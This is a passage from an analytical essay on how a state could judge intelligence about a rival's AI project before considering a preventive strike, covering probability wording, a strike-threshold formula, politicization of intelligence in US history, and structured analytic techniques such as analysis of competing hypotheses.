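| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, confidence in a judgment may depend on the logic behind it, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the subject. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A's analysts could follow the rule by writing, "It is unlikely that the campus will produce a decisive system within a year. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no source inside the laboratory." The directive also asks analysts to name the developments that would change their judgment.

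The rule has helped less than its drafters hoped. According to a National Intelligence University paper that the US government released in 2024, senior readers' questions had shown that they were confused when both measures appeared in one sentence. In 2013 a senior official told analysts to separate them in the president's daily brief, and the 2015 directive extended this to all the agencies. Disputes continued, partly because the directive never defined high, moderate and low confidence, and agencies used different criteria. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper relies on readers' questions and analysts' complaints, not experiments, so it is good evidence of confusion but cannot show how often the confusion changed a decision.

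Better drafting would not remove the deeper cause of the trouble, which is that the same facts, such as a well-placed source or a gap in the reporting, affect both the estimate of likelihood and the analysts' confidence in it. The National Intelligence University gives the example of analysts who write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this. That makes no sense, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. A's leaders should send back any estimate that combines near-certainty with low confidence.

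The threshold formula does not include confidence. If A had to decide immediately, a 70% estimate would exceed a 60% threshold whether it came from excellent sources or from rumours. Low confidence is a reason to wait, if A can. Verbal estimates can also be too imprecise to compare with the threshold. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so analysts could correctly call the project "likely" to be dangerous without telling A's leaders whether their estimate was above or below 60%.

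As at al-Kibar, A's analysts would probably be less confident about what the site could lead to than about what it is. Delaney points out that spies can track current work far better than anyone can predict the effects of an unprecedented technology. An informant might report B's latest test results but could not say whether the finished system would overpower A, because B would not know either.

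### Can anyone put numbers on *L* and *W*?

An obvious objection to the formula is that nobody can measure the loss of a country's independence or the cost of a war that has not happened. That is true, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two and on *q*. A's leaders need not price either disaster. They have to say how bad the consequences of striking would be compared with the thing they fear, and they make that comparison implicitly whenever they choose. The following thresholds show how much depends on their answer:

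| Cost of striking as a share of the loss (*W*/*L*) | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | never | 60% | 38% |
| 60% | never | never | 75% |

An adviser who wants a strike can get almost any threshold by adjusting the inputs. That is a real weakness, but an explicit assumption, such as that war would be a twentieth as bad as the outcome we fear, is easier to challenge than a feeling that the threat is intolerable. Leaders would do best to settle that ratio before anyone shows them a suspicious site.

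Specialists disagree widely about how large *L* is. The proposers of MAIM treat a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to national survival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to let a state escape nuclear retaliation. A first strike on a well-protected arsenal would need a huge number of things to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. Better missile defences would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even though its economy is tiny. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed A could keep its independence after B's breakthrough, and *L* is much smaller than the MAIM argument assumes.

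Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They answer Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence by saying that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Delaney's view of *L* falls between the two. Even a state with a decisive advantage might lose more than it gained by subduing a rival, and a rival that could copy or steal the leader's models might never fall far behind. Fearon has the stronger case on invasion, because his argument relies on limits that clever software cannot easily remove. His case is weaker on AI-driven subversion and the manipulation of leaders, and he concedes that he has no good answer to them.

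A can also reduce *L* without attacking anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. If these measures halved *L* to 50 in the running example, the threshold would double to 120%, and bombing would no longer make sense at any level of certainty.

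The main fear under *W* is nuclear war, which leads some researchers to expect that states will hold back. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) rates the probability of preventive war over AGI as low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits the formula, since a state that already had AGI might expect its strike to work better and its victim to retaliate less. Patell and Guest find that researchers differ dramatically on how likely such a war is, with the MAIM paper near the high end and Burdette and his co-authors near the low end. These are forecasts of what governments would do, which may differ from what they ought to do.

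*W* also varies with the weapon. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that if an attack has few downsides for a state, the state has little reason to refrain even when the odds of success are tiny. Suppose *W* is only 1 for a cyberattack that has a 10% chance of stopping the project. The threshold is then 1 / (0.1 × 100), or 10%, so A's estimate of 20% would justify the cyberattack, though it falls far short of the threshold for missiles. But A must include the risk of being caught. A 10% chance that B discovers the attack and responds as it would to bombing adds 3 to *W* and raises the threshold to 40%. Leaders who see few downsides to cyberattacks may overlook this risk.

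Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state that wants to stop one will be able to threaten it only with missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

### The one percent doctrine

A large enough *L* seems to justify a strike on almost no evidence. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US vice-president Dick Cheney said after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind popularised the name "one percent doctrine" for this view.

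In the running example, a 1% threshold would require *L* to be 6,000, sixty times the loss that A's leaders assumed at first. Some people would accept that figure for human extinction or permanent subjection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites economists who argue for aggressive precaution when the odds of catastrophe are deeply uncertain, because ordinary expected-value calculations then break down. This is the strongest argument for the doctrine, and a low estimate of *p* does not refute it.

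But striking a target that has nuclear weapons risks nuclear war, so it is not simply a precaution. Suppose a nuclear war would be as bad for A as B's success, and ignore all the other harms of a strike. Then *W* is the chance of nuclear war multiplied by *L*, the size of the catastrophe cancels out, and the threshold is the chance of nuclear war divided by *q*. With *q* at 0.5, a 1% chance of danger would justify an attack only if the attack carried less than a 0.5% risk of nuclear war. The doctrine also ignores whether the response would work. When *q* is 0.25 and the other figures are unchanged, the strike would not be justified even if the danger were certain, so acting as if it were certain cannot justify the strike either.

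Fearon adds that if one may assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately. Racing for such powers would make no sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government safe to trust with them. This argument applies to every advanced laboratory, so it gives A no reason to bomb this particular campus.

A belief that *L* is very large can also weaken the procedures that check *p*. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran exercises at RAND, which they describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. The newsletter Import AI describes a related risk, that teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack.

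### An innocent rival and a frightened one

The basic formula uses the same *W* whether or not B is guilty, which is unrealistic. Bombing a harmless campus would probably cost A more allies and make B's public angrier. On the other hand, a guilty B might have better weapons with which to retaliate. If *W*g is the cost of striking a dangerous project and *W*i the cost of striking a harmless one, A should strike only when

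*pqL* > *pW*g + (1 − *p*)*W*i

or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds *W*i / (*qL* − *W*g + *W*i). Keep *W*g at 30 and raise *W*i to 60, and the threshold goes from 60% to 75%. If instead an innocent B costs 30 and a guilty one 45, it is about 86%. A state that uses its most optimistic figure for both cases will be too ready to attack.

B can make the same calculation. Once it suspects that A is considering a strike, it may disperse its chips, which lowers *q*, or attack A's data centres first. The possibility that B will attack first makes restraint riskier for A. Suppose A sees a 50% chance that a frightened B will strike and do it 30 units of harm, and believes that striking first would prevent this. The net harm A expects from striking falls from 30 to 15 and its threshold from 60% to 30%, although it has learned nothing new about the campus. B's threshold may be falling for the same reason.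 It is also doubtful that striking first would prevent B's attack, since bombing a data centre would leave B's missiles in place.

Tan's model suggests that a danger common to both countries, such as an AI system that escapes human control, may not restrain them. In a race to deploy AGI, each side suffers the disaster whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares going first with waiting. Making the disaster worse therefore does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with another model, in which states choose whether to race before the contest begins, and a large enough shared danger can keep them cooperating.

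Tan writes about deployment. A strike differs because it might prevent the disaster altogether, but A's leaders should include that benefit in *L* only if A would stop its own project too. If A plans to bomb B's campus and then finish an equally risky system, the shared danger would remain, so it should not count as a reason to attack.

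## Keeping analysts independent of the leaders they serve

State A's leaders will get their figure for *p* from analysts who work for them. If the analysts can tell which answer the leaders want, the figure may shift towards it, and the threshold formula will make the result look more rigorous than it is. Keeping the two groups apart reduces this danger, but it also makes the analysts easier to ignore.

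### Kent's case for distance and Gates's for closeness

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, made the classic case for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers in his 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He had resigned from the State Department after it broke up a wartime research unit and scattered its scholars among the policy bureaus. According to Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good administration could fix most of the problems with putting analysts under policy officials, such as bosses who waste their time on trivial questions, but could not stop analysis from bending towards the boss's wishes and fears. He concluded that analysts needed their own organisation, from which they could remind decision-makers of "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting".

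Kent conceded that being too far from leaders was a greater danger for analysts than being too close. In the early 1960s the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. Davis, who worked there, writes that its analysts grew introverted and self-satisfied over the next two decades and assumed that leaders would read good work without being urged to. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger largely bypassed them. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) calls this neglect, and notes that agencies can bring it on themselves by staying out of the policy process.

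Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book, complained that intelligence officers treated the future as fixed, like a tape already printed inside a machine. He wanted forecasts that named the factors a government could influence. Following his advice, A's analysts would write that B will probably finish its system within a year if it receives the next shipment of chips, and that A might be able to delay the shipment. This would show A's leaders an alternative to bombing. It would also bring the analysts close to recommending a policy, and Kent thought analysts should never recommend one.

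Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986 and later led the whole agency, pushed its analysts to work more closely with policymakers. He had served on the National Security Council staff and thought CIA analysts understood every government except their own. He said their work could be neither relevant nor timely unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". In the running example, an analyst who does not know that A's leaders are considering missiles may write an excellent 40-page report on B's chip imports without asking whether B has copied the model to a second site.

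When analysts get too close to leaders, they usually fail by slanting their analysis, and Gates's critics accused him of this. When he faced Senate confirmation as CIA director in 1991, several analysts said he had stifled dissent and distorted estimates on Nicaragua, Afghanistan and Soviet support for terrorism. One dispute concerned a 1985 estimate of Soviet influence in Iran. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the estimate encouraged President Reagan to sell arms to the Iranian government. George Shultz, secretary of state at the time, later accused the CIA's director, William Casey, of having "cooked" the intelligence. Gates, who had approved the estimate, said that parts of it had turned out to be inaccurate but that the mistakes were honest.

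A witness named Limberg testified under oath that in 1986 Gates glanced at a paper he had requested, which found that Soviet aid to the Third World was falling. According to the Los Angeles Times, Limberg said that Gates threw the paper aside and warned the staff that he never wanted to see this happen again. Gates denied the charges against him in detail, and the Senate confirmed him. Such testimony can't establish his motives. Analysts may be unable to tell whether a manager rejected their paper because it was weak or because its conclusion was unwelcome, and in either case they may learn to avoid that conclusion.

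### How a judgment gets bent

Leaders politicize intelligence most bluntly when they order analysts to change a conclusion. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes leaders who reward compliant analysts and threaten the others. Rovner recounts that military analysts in the early 1960s had to write "Headway Reports" on Vietnam that contained only signs of progress, and understood that their careers depended on doing so.

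Leaders seldom need to be so crude. *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (Gates, 1987), written four years before his hearings, lists the methods Gates had seen: phrasing questions carefully, withholding information, broadening or narrowing an issue and, on rare occasions, using intimidation. Suppose A's president asks, "Could this campus produce a decisive system within a year?" The honest answer is almost bound to be yes. "Is it likely to?" might get a no. If the president asks only the first question, the briefing will be accurate but misleading. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) said that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers", but that rule would not help here, because the president has defined only the question.

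Leaders can also choose who does the analysis. A new agency head decides who gets promoted and which drafts go back for another review, and can influence estimates this way without editing them. The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence* describes the politicization at Gates's CIA as this subtler kind, exercised through management rather than direct pressure.

Leaders can also leave an estimate unchanged and publish only the parts that suit them. In *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, Warner (2019) cites two scholars who argue that Tony Blair's government exploited secret intelligence in this way in 2002 to justify invading Iraq. Opponents of a policy do the same. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright used a secret estimate of Soviet missiles to embarrass the defence secretary, who could not refute him without declassifying it.

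Politicization is hardest to detect when analysts work out what their readers want and supply it without being asked, because there is no order for an investigator to find. Mark Lowenthal, whose list of types of politicization War on the Rocks reproduces, describes how analysts soften their reports after earlier ones are repeatedly received badly.

Analysts can also bend a judgment to stop a policy they dislike. From 1965 until mid-1970, CIA economists wrongly insisted, against growing evidence, that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Warner reports that a CIA historian later interviewed those involved and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon an excuse to widen the war. Similarly, Gates recounts that when Secretary of State Alexander Haig blamed Moscow for international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong, and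 their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet help to terrorist groups. If A's analysts dread a war over the campus, they may understate *p* with good intentions and cause a missed alarm.

Complaints of bias are weak evidence of actual bias. Gates wrote that in 21 years he had never heard anyone call an assessment biased when they agreed with it.

### When leaders apply pressure

Leaders are free to ignore an intelligence estimate, yet they sometimes risk a scandal by trying to change one. Rovner argues that they do this because they need the estimate to persuade other people. The public assumes that intelligence agencies know secrets and have no agenda, so their agreement is unusually valuable to a leader with a doubtful case, and their open disagreement is unusually damaging.

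In his model, which he calls the oversell model, pressure requires two conditions:

1. The leader has made a public commitment and would pay a political price for backing down.
2. At least one "critical constituency" opposes or doubts the policy. This is a domestic group strong enough to wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a committed single-issue lobby.

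Neither condition is enough alone, and a leader has no reason to press analysts who already agree. Rovner compared cases in pairs, including Lyndon Johnson's handling of Vietnam intelligence, which Johnson first ignored and later politicized; Gerald Ford's use of Team B, an outside panel that challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces; and the American and British governments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than how closely analysts and leaders worked together or how much an agency depended on political leaders.

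That counts against Kent's view, because distance from the president doesn't make an agency any safer once the president needs its endorsement. The evidence is a handful of cases from two democracies, which Rovner had to interpret from partial records, so it supports the mechanism better than it measures how often pressure works. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he says the damage is that analysts present patchy information with unrealistic confidence, become attached to the conclusion, and revise it too slowly when new facts arrive.

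Judging by the model, the dangers A's analysts face would depend on the weapon their president plans to use. A president who has promised on television never to let B finish, and who needs a sceptical legislature to support air strikes, has strong reason to want an estimate without caveats. A president planning a secret cyberattack has nobody to persuade and can ignore an unhelpful estimate.

Rovner's model covers only democracies. In the Soviet Union, Yuri Andropov ran the KGB and sat on the Politburo, so in 1979 he both supplied the intelligence on Afghanistan and helped decide what to do about it. Warner writes that the KGB's reporting served Andropov's alarmist views. The Soviet army then invaded. If B's security chief has a similar double role, B's fears about A's data centres may go unchecked too.

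### What American law protects

In 1992 Congress required by law that intelligence analysis be "timely, objective, [and] independent of political considerations". After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, it passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the director of national intelligence. The act required the director to make one official responsible for the objectivity of finished analysis and to appoint another to hear analysts' complaints of bias or political pressure. ICD 203, the directive that also governs the language of probability, forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy.

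These rules give an analyst something to cite when a superior asks for a different answer. They work best against crude interference that leaves a record, such as an instruction to delete a finding. They are nearly useless against a loaded question, because an analyst can answer it while following every standard.

The analytic ombudsman, who hears complaints, can investigate and report to Congress but cannot reverse a judgment or reinstate anyone. Ombudsman Barry Zulauf's report on the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election reached the Senate in January 2021, two months after the vote. He found political distortion by both senior officials and analysts. Senior officials had altered or delayed some of the reporting on Russia, and some analysts had been reluctant to bring forward their work on China because they disliked the policies it might support. In a dispute over the campus,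 A might strike before an ombudsman had finished interviewing people.

Recorded dissents can help sooner, because agencies that contribute to a national estimate can state their disagreement in the text, where a reader can see that the analysts are divided and ask why. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) did this in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, when it rejected the claim that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But a dissent can only influence people who read it and are willing to be persuaded, and the war went ahead despite INR's objection.

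Dissent also requires an agency that can form its own view. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) defends the seemingly wasteful overlap between American agencies, arguing that it puts at least two sets of analysts, who answer to different cabinet secretaries, on any important issue. A president who pressures the CIA still has to deal with INR. But separate agencies often read the same raw reports, so a false one can mislead them all. A small circle of decision-makers can also leave an agency out, as seems to have happened with INR, which had doubts about al-Shifa.

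Gates put most faith in Congress. By 1986 the CIA was sending it about 5,000 reports a year, and members of both parties could compare a president's claims with the intelligence behind them. The Ford administration once asked for more military aid to Cambodia and found that legislators already had an assessment that the situation was hopeless. But a Congress that can block a policy is one of Rovner's critical constituencies, so it gives a president a motive to slant intelligence even as it helps to expose the slanting.

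None of these protections guarantees anyone's job. The president can dismiss the director of national intelligence, and the director can remove the officials who oversee estimates.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the US government published the main findings of an intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. In the first finding, analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Officials had been warning about an Iranian bomb for years, and some outsiders expected President George W. Bush to attack before he left office.

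Bush later wrote in his memoirs that the estimate tied his hands on the military side, because he could not explain bombing the facilities of a country that his own agencies believed had no active weapons programme. Leaders rarely admit that a published judgment made force harder to justify. Even without the estimate, Bush might not have ordered a strike, since American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and he had declined to bomb Syria's reactor earlier that year.

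Critics objected mainly to the wording. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons programme" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the enrichment that Iran was doing openly. Enrichment is the slowest part of making a bomb, so a reader who skipped the footnote could conclude that the danger had passed. The same findings included a judgment, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons, but the headlines came from the first sentence. Kissinger was among those who attacked the report in the press.

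Bush thought the evidence was valid but the presentation was too kind to Tehran at a time when American diplomats were trying to rally pressure on it. According to Warner, he ordered publication because he expected a leak, and wondered whether the analysts were overcorrecting for their mistake on Iraq or even trying to influence policy. No public evidence shows that they were. The drafting was still poor, because it was predictable that people would misread it. A similar finding that "B has halted its decisive AI programme" could be accurate about one military project while B's companies kept training larger models.

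### Iran again, and the dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June, after Israel had begun bombing Iran, reporters asked President Trump about her testimony. He said that he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said that the media had taken her testimony out of context, and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

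The administration argued that Khamenei's decision mattered less than his ability to act on it. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of civilian power, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it was irrelevant whether Khamenei had given the order to build a bomb. Critics answered that the president had overridden his own agencies on whether Iran had decided to build one, which in their view determines whether a nuclear programme is a threat. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a state can be weeks from a bomb and undecided about building it, but they disagreed about how much risk to accept. In Rovner's terms, the president's first response was neglect more than politicization, because he publicly disregarded the estimate.

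The next dispute was over the damage. A Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report, which leaked within days, suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by only months. Officials pointed out that the report was preliminary and low-confidence, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that newer intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the DIA's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason. The senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

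In May, Gabbard had already removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. The council had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States, which contradicted the president's grounds for deporting alleged members under a wartime law. Before the dismissals, Gabbard's chief of staff had asked analysts to rework the assessment, partly so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and officials cited whistleblower complaints accusing the council's acting chairman of political bias. Her critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome finding.

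The administration's stated worry had some basis, as Sihanoukville shows, and leaders are entitled to replace managers they distrust. But the council's findings remained in the published version, and outsiders have seen no evidence that would let them test the charge against its leaders. Whatever the motive, the timing was likely to make other analysts more cautious. The confrontation with Iran continued, and by March 2026 the two countries were in open conflict. A government in that position needs honest damage reports. If A bombs the campus and its analysts are afraid to report that the model survived elsewhere, A's leaders will overestimate *q* the next time they consider a strike.

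### When the experts work for AI companies

Most of the people in State A who could judge whether B's system is close to decisive would probably work for A's own AI companies, which have money at stake in the answer. A laboratory that wants subsidies or lighter regulation gains if the government believes B is about to win, while a chipmaker that wants to sell to B gains if the government believes B is far behind.

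The nearest precedent is military intelligence. Rovner cites historians who found that US Air Force analysts gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile threat than other agencies did, when the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. Analysts who supported the service's case won promotion. But the CIA and other agencies could examine much of the same evidence and disagree. A's government, by contrast, might have nobody able to tell whether a laboratory's claim about B's new training method was sound.

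The American protections would barely apply to such a company. ICD 203 binds the intelligence agencies, and an engineer who disagrees with the chief executive's briefing to the president has no right to record that disagreement in a footnote. The company also decides which of its test results the government sees. Analysts would need to work closely with its engineers to understand the technology, so Kent's fear would apply to their relationship with the engineers as well as with their leaders.

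Gates thought the CIA kept its analysis honest by giving the people who assessed a country no part in the agency's covert operations there. A could apply the same principle. Companies would supply technical facts that others can check, such as how much computing a certain kind of training run needs or how quickly someone could copy a finished model. Government analysts with no shares in the industry would estimate *p*. These analysts would need enough skill to repeat some of the tests themselves, and hiring such people is expensive when the companies pay far more.

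A could also ask firms with conflicting interests the same question and record each firm's stake beside its answer. A warning that B is close is stronger evidence when it comes from a chipmaker that hopes to sell to B than from a laboratory seeking a subsidy. The same warning from five laboratories that all want the subsidy may be little stronger as evidence than a warning from one.

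## Structured analytic techniques and the trials of them

Analysts can mislead themselves even without pressure from their superiors. If an analyst guesses that State B's campus houses a secret project, she may read each new photograph as support for the guess and never ask what else could explain it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and agencies teach structured analytic techniques largely to counter it.

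American intelligence agencies took up these techniques much more widely after they misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies were promoting the techniques strongly but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. Outside researchers have since run some experiments to test this, and the results are mostly disappointing.

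### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), for especially difficult problems. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he describes the habit he wanted to break. Most analysts pick the answer that feels right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They overlook the possibility that the same evidence supports other answers equally well. ACH makes them compare several explanations at once, in eight steps:

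1. List the possible explanations, with help from people of different backgrounds.
2. List the important evidence and arguments. These include the analysts' own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't seen.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
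4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where the table shows a need, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is by trying to disprove it.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were false or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Write down which future events would show that the situation is not what the analysts thought.

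In the fifth and most unusual step, the analyst compares the hypotheses mainly by the marks against them. Heuer thought the one with the fewest was probably the most likely. He gave much less weight to marks in a hypothesis's favour, since anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. But he did not want analysts to rely on the table alone. An analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left something out of the table and should add it.

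Heuer also warned analysts not to confuse an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested several. Lack of evidence counts against a hypothesis only if analysts could expect to see evidence when the hypothesis is true, and a government hiding its preparations would leave little to see. Heuer believed ACH would have made analysts consider that India might be hiding them. He may be right, but he was judging in hindsight, and one failure by analysts who didn't use a technique cannot show that the technique works.

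### State B's campus in a matrix

Suppose A's analysts consider four hypotheses about what the campus will mainly do over the next year. B may be secretly trying to build a decisive system, a company there may be training an ordinary commercial model, the company may only be running existing models for its customers, or B may be exaggerating its progress to impress or frighten other states. In this invented table, C means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis and I means it is inconsistent.

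| Evidence | Secret push | Commercial training | Serving customers | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use is rising | C | C | C | C |
| B has bought many advanced chips | C | C | C | C |
| Security at the campus is tighter | C | C | C | C |
| Researchers have stopped publishing | C | C | C | C |
| Little data leaves the campus for customers | C | C | I | C |
| B's officials keep hinting at a breakthrough | I | C | C | C |
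| Intercepted messages discuss an unfinished training run | C | C | I | I |

The first four facts fit every explanation, even though they would make the most alarming briefing. A growing cloud business needs more power and chips. Any AI company has trade secrets to guard, and may stop its researchers from publishing them. A bluffing government would buy chips where A could see the purchase, and could run them on pointless work.

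Evidence of this kind does not help an analyst choose between the hypotheses. Heuer suggested that analysts could replace the marks with numbers by asking how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Dividing the probability under one hypothesis by the probability under another gives the likelihood ratio. If rising power use is 90% probable under all four hypotheses, every ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1. An analyst updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. If A put the probability of the secret push at 20% before it saw these four facts, it should still put it at 20% afterwards.

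Only the last three rows separate the hypotheses. Commercial training has no marks against it, the secret push and exaggeration have one each, and serving customers has two, so commercial training comes out ahead. The sixth step shows that this lead is fragile. If the hints came from a boastful salesman who knows nothing about the project, they no longer count against a secret push, which then ties with commercial training. If B planted the intercepted messages, exaggeration ties as well, because a bluffing government might well plant them. With both changes, A has learned only that the campus is probably not serving customers. A's leaders would then know that the judgment depends on two facts out of seven and could send collectors to check them.

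The table can also mislead, because a C doesn't show how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose A has narrowed the explanations to a secret push, at 20%, and commercial training, at 80%. Tighter security is consistent with both, but the analysts think security this strict is twice as probable under a secret push. The odds of a secret push then rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and its probability from 20% to 33%. An analyst who deleted the row because every entry was a C would have missed this change.

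Counting the rows in a table of evidence can overstate the evidence when several rows come from one source. The analysts who studied al-Shifa could have filled three rows with findings that all relied on the same soil sample, and the table would not have shown that they did.

ACH works best when the hypotheses exclude one another, and at an AI site they may not. Analysts studying al-Kibar could rule out a power station because the building had no power lines. But a company could train a model purely for profit and find that it had built a decisive system, using the same chips, staff and training run that a secret project would have used. A's analysts could reword the hypotheses to separate what B intends from what the system will be able to do, but little that A can observe would be evidence about either. The method therefore protects better against misreading a site's function than against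 misjudging how dangerous the programme is.

### Other checks on the same case

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they have taken for granted and ask what would follow if it were wrong. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that found four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. The paper weighed the evidence for and against each assumption, noted what was unknown, and considered whether the assumption had once been true but no longer was. A's analysts might find they had all assumed that a decisive system needs one enormous campus. If better algorithms have made that false, the real project could be elsewhere, and bombing this site would achieve little.

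A deception check starts with the source of the key evidence. Heuer advises analysts to ask whether the other government knows about the source, and to consider what a deception planner there could do, gain and risk. For the intercepted messages, A would ask whether B knows that A reads that channel. If B knows, the messages are much weaker evidence of a real training run.

Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and then watch for. A's team might agree today to lower its estimate if the company puts the new model on sale within three months, and to raise it if B moves the company's leading researchers to a military site. Heuer advises fixing the list early because people readily explain away an inconvenient event once it has happened. A good list is difficult to draft, and Artner and colleagues found that papers describing several possible futures often named indicators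 too general to detect or measure easily.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes an explanation of why. A's planners might suppose that it is a year after the strike and that investigators have found only servers for a shopping service. One planner might write that nobody asked the power company who it was billing, a check that A can still make before the attack. Because everyone has been assigned to find faults, people can voice doubts without appearing disloyal.

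### How often analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues examined three small sets of American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Of the 63 papers, 18 explicitly used a structured technique: six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and eight of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Most of the 18 set out alternative futures. None is recorded as using ACH, though some analysts may have used it in preparation without mentioning it.

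The papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes and were clearer about their assumptions. Many of the others were excellent, but they tended to assume that current trends would continue. This comparison cannot show that the techniques caused the difference, because more careful analysts may also be more willing to use them. The papers that used techniques dealt mainly with what might happen in future, not with hidden facts about the present, so the sample offers almost no evidence on whether the techniques would help A judge what the campus is doing now.

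In the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, the intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and found that one in three never used structured analytic techniques. Analysts who had training or thought the techniques valuable used them more. He found no significant link between use and time pressure, although analysts who avoid the techniques often say they take too long. This finding suggests that an extra week before a strike would not by itself persuade A's sceptical analysts to draw up a matrix.

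### Fifty analysts and four invented tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the most informative trials. The participants were 50 analysts training at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. A random half had half a day of ACH training before the test, and the others had it afterwards. In the same session the analysts answered a questionnaire that a 2018 paper used to compare ACH with pooled judgments.

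The task was to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts received 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and were told how common each trait was in each tribe. They also knew each tribe's share of the population, which is called a base rate. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining base rates with new evidence:

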